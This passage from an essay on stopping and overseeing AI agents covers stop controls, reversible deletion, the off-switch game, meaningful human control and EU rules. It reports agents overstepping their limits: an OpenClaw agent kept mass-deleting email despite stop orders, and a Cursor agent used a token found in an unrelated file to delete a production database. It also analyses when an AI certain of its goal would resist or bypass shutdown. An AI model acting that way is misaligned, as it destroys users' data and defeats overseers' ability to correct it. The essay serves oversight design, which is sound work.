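A pause is also less disruptive than a stop, so people are more willing to use it. Herrmann observes that when a restart is slow and expensive, people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let a doubtful process run on or work around it. A weaker suspicion is also enough to justify a pause. At minute 55 on the shared drive, a halt that wasted work equal to 600 files was worthwhile only if the suspicion was above 9 per cent. If a pause wastes the equivalent of only 60 files, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

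Herrmann wants interventions to end by themselves. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in can trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would avoid this. Automatic resumption would be dangerous on the shared drive, where the agent would start deleting again while the employee was at lunch. It suits a system that protects people, but an agent that someone has halted because it was doing damage should stay halted until a person restarts it.

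Herrmann also ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take. The lowest is a simple interruption, such as halting automatic parking until a group of children has passed. The higher levels are, in order, taking detailed control, changing a rule for the current case, experimenting, setting rules for later, and adjusting several processes that affect one another. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions, not from experiments. They still suggest that in an emergency an interface should offer the least demanding commands first and leave changes to the rules until the harm has stopped.

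Herrmann argues that, for any of these commands, the interface should make clear when the intervention begins and ends and who is in control. The controls should be quick to reach, and their effects easy to reverse. The system should also record each intervention for people to review, because frequent interventions of the same kind are a sign that the system needs a permanent change. Employers' support matters too, since many employees will overrule an AI system only if their organisation backs them. Herrmann knew of no empirical studies supporting such requirements and no complete interface that met them.

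### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an AI agent deleting her email while she ordered it to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) identifies the agent as OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The account comes from Yue's posts and screenshots.

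The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's messages to her OpenClaw agent. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its earlier text and lost the instruction to wait. It then began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer and halted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written summary in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

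Yue saw the problem, understood it and sent a clear command within about a minute of her first question, but the return channel failed. OpenClaw's code offers a likely explanation. According to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change made soon afterwards, OpenClaw had until then recognised only six words as orders to abort ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt"), along with the command "/stop". It compared the whole message with this list, so "stop" alone would have ended the run, but "Stop don't do anything" would have gone to the model as ordinary text. This is an inference from the code, because Yue's posts explain the lost instruction but not the failed messages.

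The change added two of Yue's three orders to the list and made the program ignore punctuation at the end of a message. The developers then added the third, "do not do that", according to OpenClaw's release notes (2026). A longer list helps, but someone in a panic may still type a phrase that isn't on it. The program can't react to every message containing "stop", or it would abort when a user asked it to find a bus stop. A button avoids both problems because it sends the same signal every time.

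Other gaps in the stop controls took longer to find. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for a fault that made "/stop" do nothing while the program was compressing a long conversation at the user's request. OpenClaw's *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to end any background process it has started, which sends the command back through the model.

### What a stop command needs

A stop command needs its own path, outside the agent's reasoning. If the command is just another message in the conversation, the model must first read it and then interpret it correctly. Suppose the agent on the shared drive deletes one of its 90 folders at each step and reads messages only between steps. A step takes about 33 seconds, so a message waits 17 seconds on average, while the agent deletes about 330 more files. A separate program that blocks the agent's access to the drive could act within a second,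 limiting the further loss to about 20 files, regardless of how the model interpreted the message.

Guidance for AI agents now largely agrees that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any time, through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. The guidance also favours letting operators slow an agent's actions or cut it off from sensitive data before they resort to shutting it down. Whoever runs the computers on which the agent acts has to be able to reverse its effects as well as halt it. European law already requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems (see the next section), but a stop button can meet the wording of that requirement even if the command then waits in a queue.

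tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* describes software for controlling small motors in which ordinary requests wait until the connection is free, but the stop command skips the queue. The command halts continuous motion, but a motor that has been ordered to move to a set position completes the move regardless. An operator who sees a hand in the way during such a move needs another way to stop the motor, such as cutting the power.

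The person also needs to know what the command has done. An acknowledgement shows only that the system has received it. On the shared drive, a full reply would come in four parts:

| Message | What it tells the employee |
|---|---|
| "Stop received, 14:02:10" | The command reached the control program |
| "Agent halted, 14:02:11" | The agent can issue no new deletions |
| "3,000 queued deletions discarded" | Commands already issued will not take effect |
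| "51,760 files, unchanged for 10 seconds" | The deletions have ended |

The last message should come from a fresh count by the drive, not from the agent. Without an acknowledgement, a person can't tell a slow command from a broken one and may keep repeating it. If the control program normally replies within a second, the interface could warn the person after three seconds and offer another route, such as withdrawing the agent's permission to delete. Two routes that each fail 5 per cent of the time will fail together only once in 400 attempts on average, provided their failures are independent, unlike those of two buttons that send messages through the same chat app.

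OpenClaw has been inconsistent about confirming stop commands. According to its documentation, the reply to "/stop" includes the number of subordinate agents it has stopped. A separate command for ending such agents gave no confirmation, according to *slash commands*, a copy of the program's documentation from February 2026.

Finally, the system needs a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm once it has stopped. Stopping partway through a task can leave it in an unsafe state. A car that stops in the fast lane, for example, is a hazard. An agent that stops partway through a payroll run leaves some staff unpaid, and running it again from the beginning could pay others twice. The order of steps can also affect whether stopping is safe. If an agent archives a file by copying it and then deleting the original, stopping between the two steps leaves a harmless extra copy. If it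 instead deletes the original first and holds the contents in memory, stopping before it writes the copy destroys the file.

Database engineers deal with this by grouping steps into transactions, each of which either finishes or has no effect. A stop command then lets the current transaction finish or reverses it, which takes longer for larger transactions. The agent on the shared drive can halt cleanly in a twentieth of a second if each file is its own transaction, but it may take half a minute if a whole folder is one transaction. An interface can offer both "stop at the next safe point" and "stop now", as long as it shows what "stop now" might break.

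### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Crane, is the main account. The agent was working on a test version of the system when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. The agent deleted it with a single command, which took nine seconds.

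Crane quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. This self-report is weak evidence of what happened, but the command itself is not in dispute. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says nothing warned him that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

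Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but more than 60 times too slow to have prevented the harm. Even a perfect stop button would have made no difference, because the harm was complete before anyone had a reason to press it.

When someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, this gap affected another customer, with no AI agent involved. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume by direct command, and a Railway employee replied that this route bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. Railway closed the gap within days of the PocketOS deletion. If it had done so earlier, Crane, who responded in ten minutes, would have had almost 48 hours left to undo the deletion.

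According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS suffered a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and he spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. People can plan around an undo option only if they know it exists and how long it takes.

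Yue had minutes to act but no working command, so a better way to stop the system would have helped her. It would not have helped Crane, because no command could have worked in time. Keeping deletions reversible for a period could have helped them both, since Yue could have restored her emails after reaching the computer.

### How design creates time

Designers can lengthen the intervention window or reduce what is lost in each minute of it. The table applies several measures to the case in which the employee relies on summaries sent every 15 minutes, stops the agent in minute 18 and permanently loses 9,600 files.

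| Measure | Permanent loss | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,600 files | – |
| Delayed deletion: the drive keeps deleted files for 48 hours | None | Storage, and unwanted files linger for two days |
| Rate limit: at most 100 deletions a minute | 800 files | A clean-up of 30,000 files takes 5 hours instead of 25 minutes |
| Automatic hold: the agent halts after every 100 deletions until someone approves more | 100 files | 300 approvals for the same clean-up |
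| Staged execution: the agent proposes a list, and the drive deletes nothing until someone accepts it | None | Nothing happens until someone reviews the list |
| Separate backup every night | Work done since the last backup | Storage, and time to restore |

With the rate limit, the first file still expires after ten minutes, but the agent would need ten hours to empty the drive. The automatic hold loses 100 files only because the employee waits for the next summary. If the hold sent an alert immediately and the employee responded in three minutes, every file would survive. Only the night's backup would also help if the drive itself failed.

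A hold has to cover every way of reaching the same result. Railway's 48-hour grace period initially covered deletions made through its website but not those made by programs. Even after Railway changed this, in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a database volume learned from a reply that the grace period applies to deleting a volume but apparently not to wiping its contents.

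The person also has to find out that the hold has begun. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume. That works if the customer reads the email, but an agent clearing out the inbox might delete it first. Crane asks that destructive commands require a confirmation an agent can't complete itself, for example by text message. This would at least involve a person, although people who receive many such messages may approve them without reading them.

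Some effects can't be undone later. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the guide to an emergency command in a smaller agent program, lists network requests already on their way as a limitation. For these, the system has to pause before acting, as when an email program waits 30 seconds before sending.

Backups need to be separate from whatever might destroy the original. Copies that mirror the original protect against a broken machine, but they can also repeat a mistaken command. This is an old problem and not specific to AI. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that keeping copies in more than one region did not stop the deletion, and only a backup with another company saved the data.

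Delay has a price, so a longer hold isn't always better. Suppose that a fraction q of deletions are mistakes, each costing L if it becomes permanent, that holding a deletion costs c an hour, and that the time until someone notices a mistake follows an exponential distribution with mean m. The expected cost of a hold of h hours is

ch + qL e^(−h/m)

which is lowest when

h = m ln(qL / (cm))

If 1 deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that costs $50,000, and people take 12 hours on average to notice it, the best hold lasts about 17 hours when holding costs a dollar an hour. At ten cents an hour, it lasts about 45 hours, close to Railway's 48. These figures are illustrative, and real delays in noticing probably have a longer tail because people go on holiday.

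The drawback of a delay also depends on what the system delays. Someone who has mistakenly published a file containing a password needs it to disappear at once. A system can hide the file from everyone immediately and postpone only the permanent erasure, so the person still has time to undo the deletion.

### The off-switch game

Holds and separate stop paths work whether or not the agent cooperates. Researchers have also studied when a machine would have a reason to cooperate. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a machine that is uncertain about its goal can have a reason to let a person switch it off.

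In their game, a robot considers an action that has value U for a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is deleting an old folder. With probability 0.6 the folder is clutter and deleting it is worth +10. With probability 0.4 somebody needs it and the value is −20. The robot's options are worth

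- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the deletion only when it is good. In general, the gain over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person always decides correctly, the gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero. The robot treats being switched off as evidence that the action was bad, so it has no reason to prevent the shutdown. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the folder is clutter with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, a gain of only 0.2.

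### What should happen if nobody answers

The game assumes that the person always answers. The following extension is an illustration and not part of the published game. Suppose the person answers in time only with probability p, and that their answer is always right. If the robot proceeds when it hears nothing, the expected value is

6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2

If it halts when it hears nothing, the value is 6p.

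| Chance of an answer in time, p | Proceed on silence | Halt on silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 |

If p is the chance that the person answers, halting without an answer is better than proceeding by 2(1 − p), so the choice matters most when an answer is least likely. When that chance is below 25 per cent, a robot that proceeds without an answer does worse than one that never attempts the deletion.

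Whether a system should halt or proceed when the person doesn't answer depends on the average value of acting without an answer and on the loss from halting. If a wrong deletion meant a loss of 10 instead of 20, acting without an answer would be worth +2 on average, and proceeding on silence would be better than halting by 2(1 − p). In the original example, if an unanswered halt leaves a job half done, with a loss of k, halting is the better default only while k is less than 2.

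A hold can improve on both defaults. Suppose the employee has a 50 per cent chance of answering before the deletion but a 95 per cent chance of answering within 48 hours, and that restoring the folder within that time loses nothing. Proceeding with a delayed deletion is worth 8 × 0.95 − 2 = 5.6, compared with 3 for halting for good after the first silence. An agent that kept its proposal open for the full 48 hours would score slightly higher, at 5.7, but the work would have to wait for the answer. For an agent with many small reversible tasks, proceeding under a hold may be the best use of everyone's time. It is a poor choice for an irreversible task, because silence then leads directly to the loss.

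### Human error and machine certainty

The case for deferring depends on the quality of the person's answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Adults make mistakes too, and if the person approves every good deletion but also a share *a* of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 8*a*. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. At that rate, deferring would be worth −0.9, which is better than acting without asking but worse than leaving the folder alone. The numbers come from different settings, so this only illustrates how asking for approval can make a bad action more likely than not attempting it would.

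Time pressure makes such errors more likely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to human errors of any pattern, including those that occur because people cannot process data fast enough, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. A short intervention window can therefore make people both less likely to answer and more likely to answer badly.

A robot may also bypass the person if it is certain of an action's value. If it is sure that the deletion is worth +10 and expects the person to refuse it by mistake 5 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about U has a reason to defer only if the person never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a machine dealing with imperfect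 people leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, because the expected harm from people's errors may still outweigh the benefit of deferring.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything and achieve little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Questions also take up the person's attention. The original game includes no penalty for asking, but at 99 per cent confidence the gain from deferring is only 0.2, so even a small penalty would make acting the better choice.

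The doubt also has to be about the right things. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why AI systems might resist human override, cites an analysis by Ryan Carey in which a machine with mistaken assumptions about people's values or rationality can keep resisting correction despite being designed not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if the robot could learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide what to do.

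The OpenClaw and PocketOS incidents don't test this theory, because nothing in either account suggests that the agent was protecting itself or weighing the value of deferring. OpenClaw's stop messages probably failed because of a list of words, and Cursor finished before anyone could object. The theory gives a reason to build machines that accept correction, but people still need a reliable way to stop a machine that is certain and wrong.

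The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

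| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. So even when the assistant shares the user's goals and the user reasons perfectly, the assistant sometimes has a reason to act without asking.

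The reason disappears if the assistant can tell the user which code it has. The user then runs the code only when it matches the computer, and the average rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial messages are less dependable, because in some of their games a limited channel raised the value the two could achieve together but led the assistant to defer less often.

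## Responsibility when a person cannot act in time

An organisation can give a supervisor a clear display, a working stop button and the authority to press it, but still leave them too little time to use it. If harm follows, someone has to decide whether the supervisor was ever in control and who should be held responsible.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Many governments accepted the principle, but engineers and lawmakers had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions:

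- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what a system would have done in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent that deletes files by age may remove only clutter for months, but it doesn't track the reason people want clutter removed, because it would also delete an old contract that is still in force.

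Under tracing, a person can be held responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive.

Neither condition requires a person to act at the last moment. In split-second emergencies, pilots normally defer to systems that steer the aircraft away from a collision. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether the equipment will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check reasonably easy.

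### A supervisor with three seconds

Suppose a supervisor is watching an agent that manages a company's storage. The agent issues a command to erase a volume, the screen shows the command, and three seconds later the data are permanently lost. The supervisor understands the agent and has full authority to halt it. But drivers asked to take over from an automated car need nearly three seconds on average just to begin responding, and this supervisor also has to work out what is on the volume.

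Suppose the supervisor halts a bad erasure in time with probability *a* and never halts a good one. The agent then erases the volume with probability 1 if the supervisor would agree and 1 − *a* if they would object. The difference, *a*, measures how far the outcome depends on the supervisor's reasons. This measure is an illustration and not part of the published account. If the supervisor succeeds one time in 50, *a* is 2 per cent, and 98 per cent of the erasures they would object to go ahead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not respond perfectly and that people must set a reasonable threshold, but a 2 per cent success rate would hardly meet one.

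The agent could still track the reasons of someone other than the supervisor. If an engineer had blocked the agent from erasing any volume that customers had used in the past week, whether it could erase a volume would depend on recent customer use, which the company cares about, even if the supervisor did nothing.

The tracing condition is less helpful here because, read literally, it could be met by a supervisor who knows exactly how the agent works and expects to take the blame but can do nothing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) rules this out by requiring that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. The supervisor has the authority but not the ability. A definition in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), taken from earlier work, explicitly requires that people can make informed choices "within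 adequate timeframes".

It is also possible that nobody meets the tracing condition. The engineer may know the agent's limits but assume the supervisor will catch its mistakes, while the supervisor accepts responsibility but overestimates the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

### The moral crumple zone

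When responsibility is unclear, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred the level from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running with a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

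Time was also short on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. In principle the pilots had time to recover by lowering the nose. But the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. Elish points out that under the certification rules an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be blamed under those rules.

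In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Operators in these cases did make mistakes, and the Uber driver may have been watching a television show. Elish argues that their share of the blame was out of proportion to their control. A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, and she includes a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the software error, and investigators had worked on the case for months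 before the public heard of it.

Approval requests could easily put the user of an AI agent in this position. After a disaster, the log would record that an employee clicked "allow", but perhaps not that this was the 150th request they had received that day or that its wording obscured what the command would do.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

Laws can also assign people checks they are unable to perform. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents. These include the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review".

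Green argues that most research finds people cannot reliably check algorithms. A policy that permits an algorithm because a person will check it therefore makes a flawed system look legitimate without correcting its flaws. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

The size of the effect depends on what regulators assume. Suppose a regulator will accept at most ten serious errors a year from a system that would make 50 without review. If the regulator assumes that reviewers catch 90 per cent, it expects five errors and approves the system. If reviewers actually catch only 14 per cent, about the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, they prevent seven errors and 43 remain. The mistaken assumption has led the regulator to approve a system it would otherwise have rejected.

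Most of Green's examples come from courts, policing and welfare, where officials often have more than a few seconds to decide. Human oversight fails there for other reasons, such as officials relying too much on the algorithm, and a short intervention window makes these problems worse. Green's argument is weaker where good design has made oversight more effective, as the Cumulative Consent Ledger may have done. But Green's remedy allows for such cases, since it would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win approval in a public review before using it.

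### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
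- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as education and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

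Even then, Article 14 will not cover every agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that organizes files on an ordinary office drive would probably fall outside Article 14, even if it could destroy every file on it.

Article 14 also sets no standard for how soon a warning must appear, how long the overseer must have to respond, or how quickly a stop must take effect. A court might interpret effective oversight to require that someone can act in time. Manheim and Homewood (2025) worry in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the Act leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. A useful standard could require developers to show, in unannounced trials, that nearly all overseers can halt the system before harm becomes irreversible.

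### "The Law of Stop"

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that lawmakers should regulate the capacity to halt separately from the supervisor's role. Stopping is narrower than oversight because it is a last resort for when ordinary safeguards have failed, but it is also broader because it doesn't have to involve a person. For example, a chemical plant can shut itself down when a reading crosses a threshold, and only then call an operator. A law that begins with the human overseer does not cover such a stop.

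According to Perez, the law has to settle what can be stopped and where, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Article 14 covers only part of this. It requires the developer to build the stop function and the organisation using the system to arrange oversight, but it doesn't specify who may order a stop or who is liable if the stop fails, comes too late or was unnecessary.

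People may not press a stop button even when they have plenty of time. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but the first shows that a visible button and permission to press it are not enough to ensure that someone will.

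Perez also had two AI models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. For 632 of these, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of those cases and technology in 126. Among autonomous systems the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that delete files. The overall share of legal gaps also depends on a decision to count harms such as deepfakes as legal problems.

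As a remedy, Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where an agent can be halted, together with emergency public powers over the computing infrastructure and access for regulators to the evidence. Further rules would prepare for stops that fail, with backup channels and ways to contain and repair the damage. These backup rules may matter more when agents act at machine speed, since even a working stop could not have saved PocketOS's database.

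### Three answers to machine speed

People who favour better interfaces argue that a person knows things an automated safeguard can't. No detector could have told which invoices the accounts team needed, and a rule written in advance can't cover a situation that nobody foresaw. Many failures of supervision also come from poor displays. In the ledger experiment, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed the combined effect than when they saw an ordinary prompt. Liu and Xu recommend interfaces that match the way people think, and would let AI systems decide routine matters while people keep the final decision on high-risk ones. Giving up on supervisors could also make them worse, because people who never intervene lose the skill to do so. In their view, people who favour better interfaces would treat a three-second limit on responding as a design fault, to be fixed by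 warning people earlier or slowing the action down.

Others would have automatic safeguards act first, within limits that people set beforehand. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which often detects and corrects them afterwards. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers define its limits and software enforces them. This lets people use their judgement when they have time to think. Such a system may respond to human reasons better than one that depends on a hurried person. Anthropic's screening, for example, blocked most of the planted commands that its testers approved. But designers need a formal description of every situation in which the limits must hold, which they have for fuel injection but not for an agent with an open-ended task.

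The strictest answer is not to deploy systems that can cause harm faster than anyone can respond. Bainbridge reached a version of this conclusion for industrial plants in 1983. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that warnings of a nuclear attack were false. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, while automated systems now decide in milliseconds. The essay recommends first asking whether automation is the right choice. Manheim and Homewood cite a stronger claim by Mitchell and colleagues, that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. The moral case for not deploying such systems is that the people who would be harmed usually never agreed to the risk, and a supervisor who can't act gives them false reassurance. The drawback is that society loses the systems' benefits, which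 can depend on the same speed. Emergency braking, for example, prevents crashes because it acts quickly, but that speed also leaves the driver no time to correct it.

### Where the three answers part

Much of the disagreement is about whether designers can make harms slow or reversible. If a storage company holds deleted volumes for two days, a good interface may be enough to let a person recover them in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing the surroundings as well as the machine, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. But nobody can take back a leaked password or undo an injury, and some tasks lose their value if they are delayed. The case against deployment is strongest when designers can't make the harm slow or reversible.

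Automatic safeguards also have to fail independently of each other and of the agent. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both, but if the second misses half of what the first misses, 5 per cent do. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, but Elish describes how the backup cooling failed because workers had left valves closed two days earlier. Attackers can also target the safeguard itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

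AI safeguards from different companies may make the same mistakes. Perez used two models from rival laboratories to classify incidents, then re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed. Five needed a different classification. A simple limit on the number of deletions is more likely to fail independently of AI safeguards, because it doesn't interpret anything.

Someone also has to answer for a safeguard when it fails. If it acts before any supervisor can, responsibility should rest with whoever set its limits, because that was the important human decision. Existing law doesn't always work this way. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have upheld this even though software now does much of the flying. If the law treats users of AI agents the same way, an organisation could rely on automatic safeguards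 and still leave its employees to take the blame. The organisation should instead name the person who sets the limits and give them the time and authority to test them. If no developer or deployer will accept responsibility for a fast and irreversible action, that is a good reason not to let an agent perform it.

### Longer tasks and many agents at once

A supervisor with several agents has to deal with one problem while others wait. Suppose each agent has a problem every two hours on average, at random times, and the supervisor handles problems in order, taking three minutes on average. In a standard queueing model, the share of problems that take longer than w minutes to resolve, including the wait, is

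P(T > w) = e^(−(1 − nλh)w/h)

where n is the number of agents, λ is the rate of problems per agent, and h is the average handling time.

| Agents per supervisor | Average time to resolve a problem | Problems that take longer than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 min | 4% |
| 10 | 4 min | 8% |
| 20 | 6 min | 19% |
| 30 | 12 min | 43% |
| 36 | 30 min | 72% |

With 40 agents, the supervisor never catches up. An interface that halved the handling time would cut the share of late responses with 30 agents from 43 per cent to under 2 per cent. But if the organisation responded by giving the supervisor 70 agents, the share would return to 43 per cent.

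Longer tasks give the supervisor more to read before judging what is happening. But longer tasks can also make supervision easier if the agent saves its irreversible steps for one point near the end, where the supervisor can review them together.

Automatic safeguards cope better with large numbers of agents than people do, because requests don't have to wait in a queue. However, a blind spot in a shared safeguard affects every agent that relies on it. Longer tasks also take agents into situations that the people who set the limits did not foresee. Perez describes an assistant that drifts away from its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify stopping it. Limits on individual actions would miss this drift, so safeguards also need limits on the total effect, such as the number of files deleted in a day.

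People may also have to stop many agents at once. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face's defenders stopped the attack without knowing where it came from.

The risk an organisation takes on when it deploys agents grows with their number. If one agent causes an irreversible harm once in 1,000 days on average, 30 such agents will cause one about every 33 days. The risk depends less on how long a task takes than on what the agent is permitted to do. An agent that drafts documents for ten hours may be unable to cause sudden harm, while one that runs for a minute with permission to erase a database can. An organisation can therefore deploy an agent but withhold that permission.
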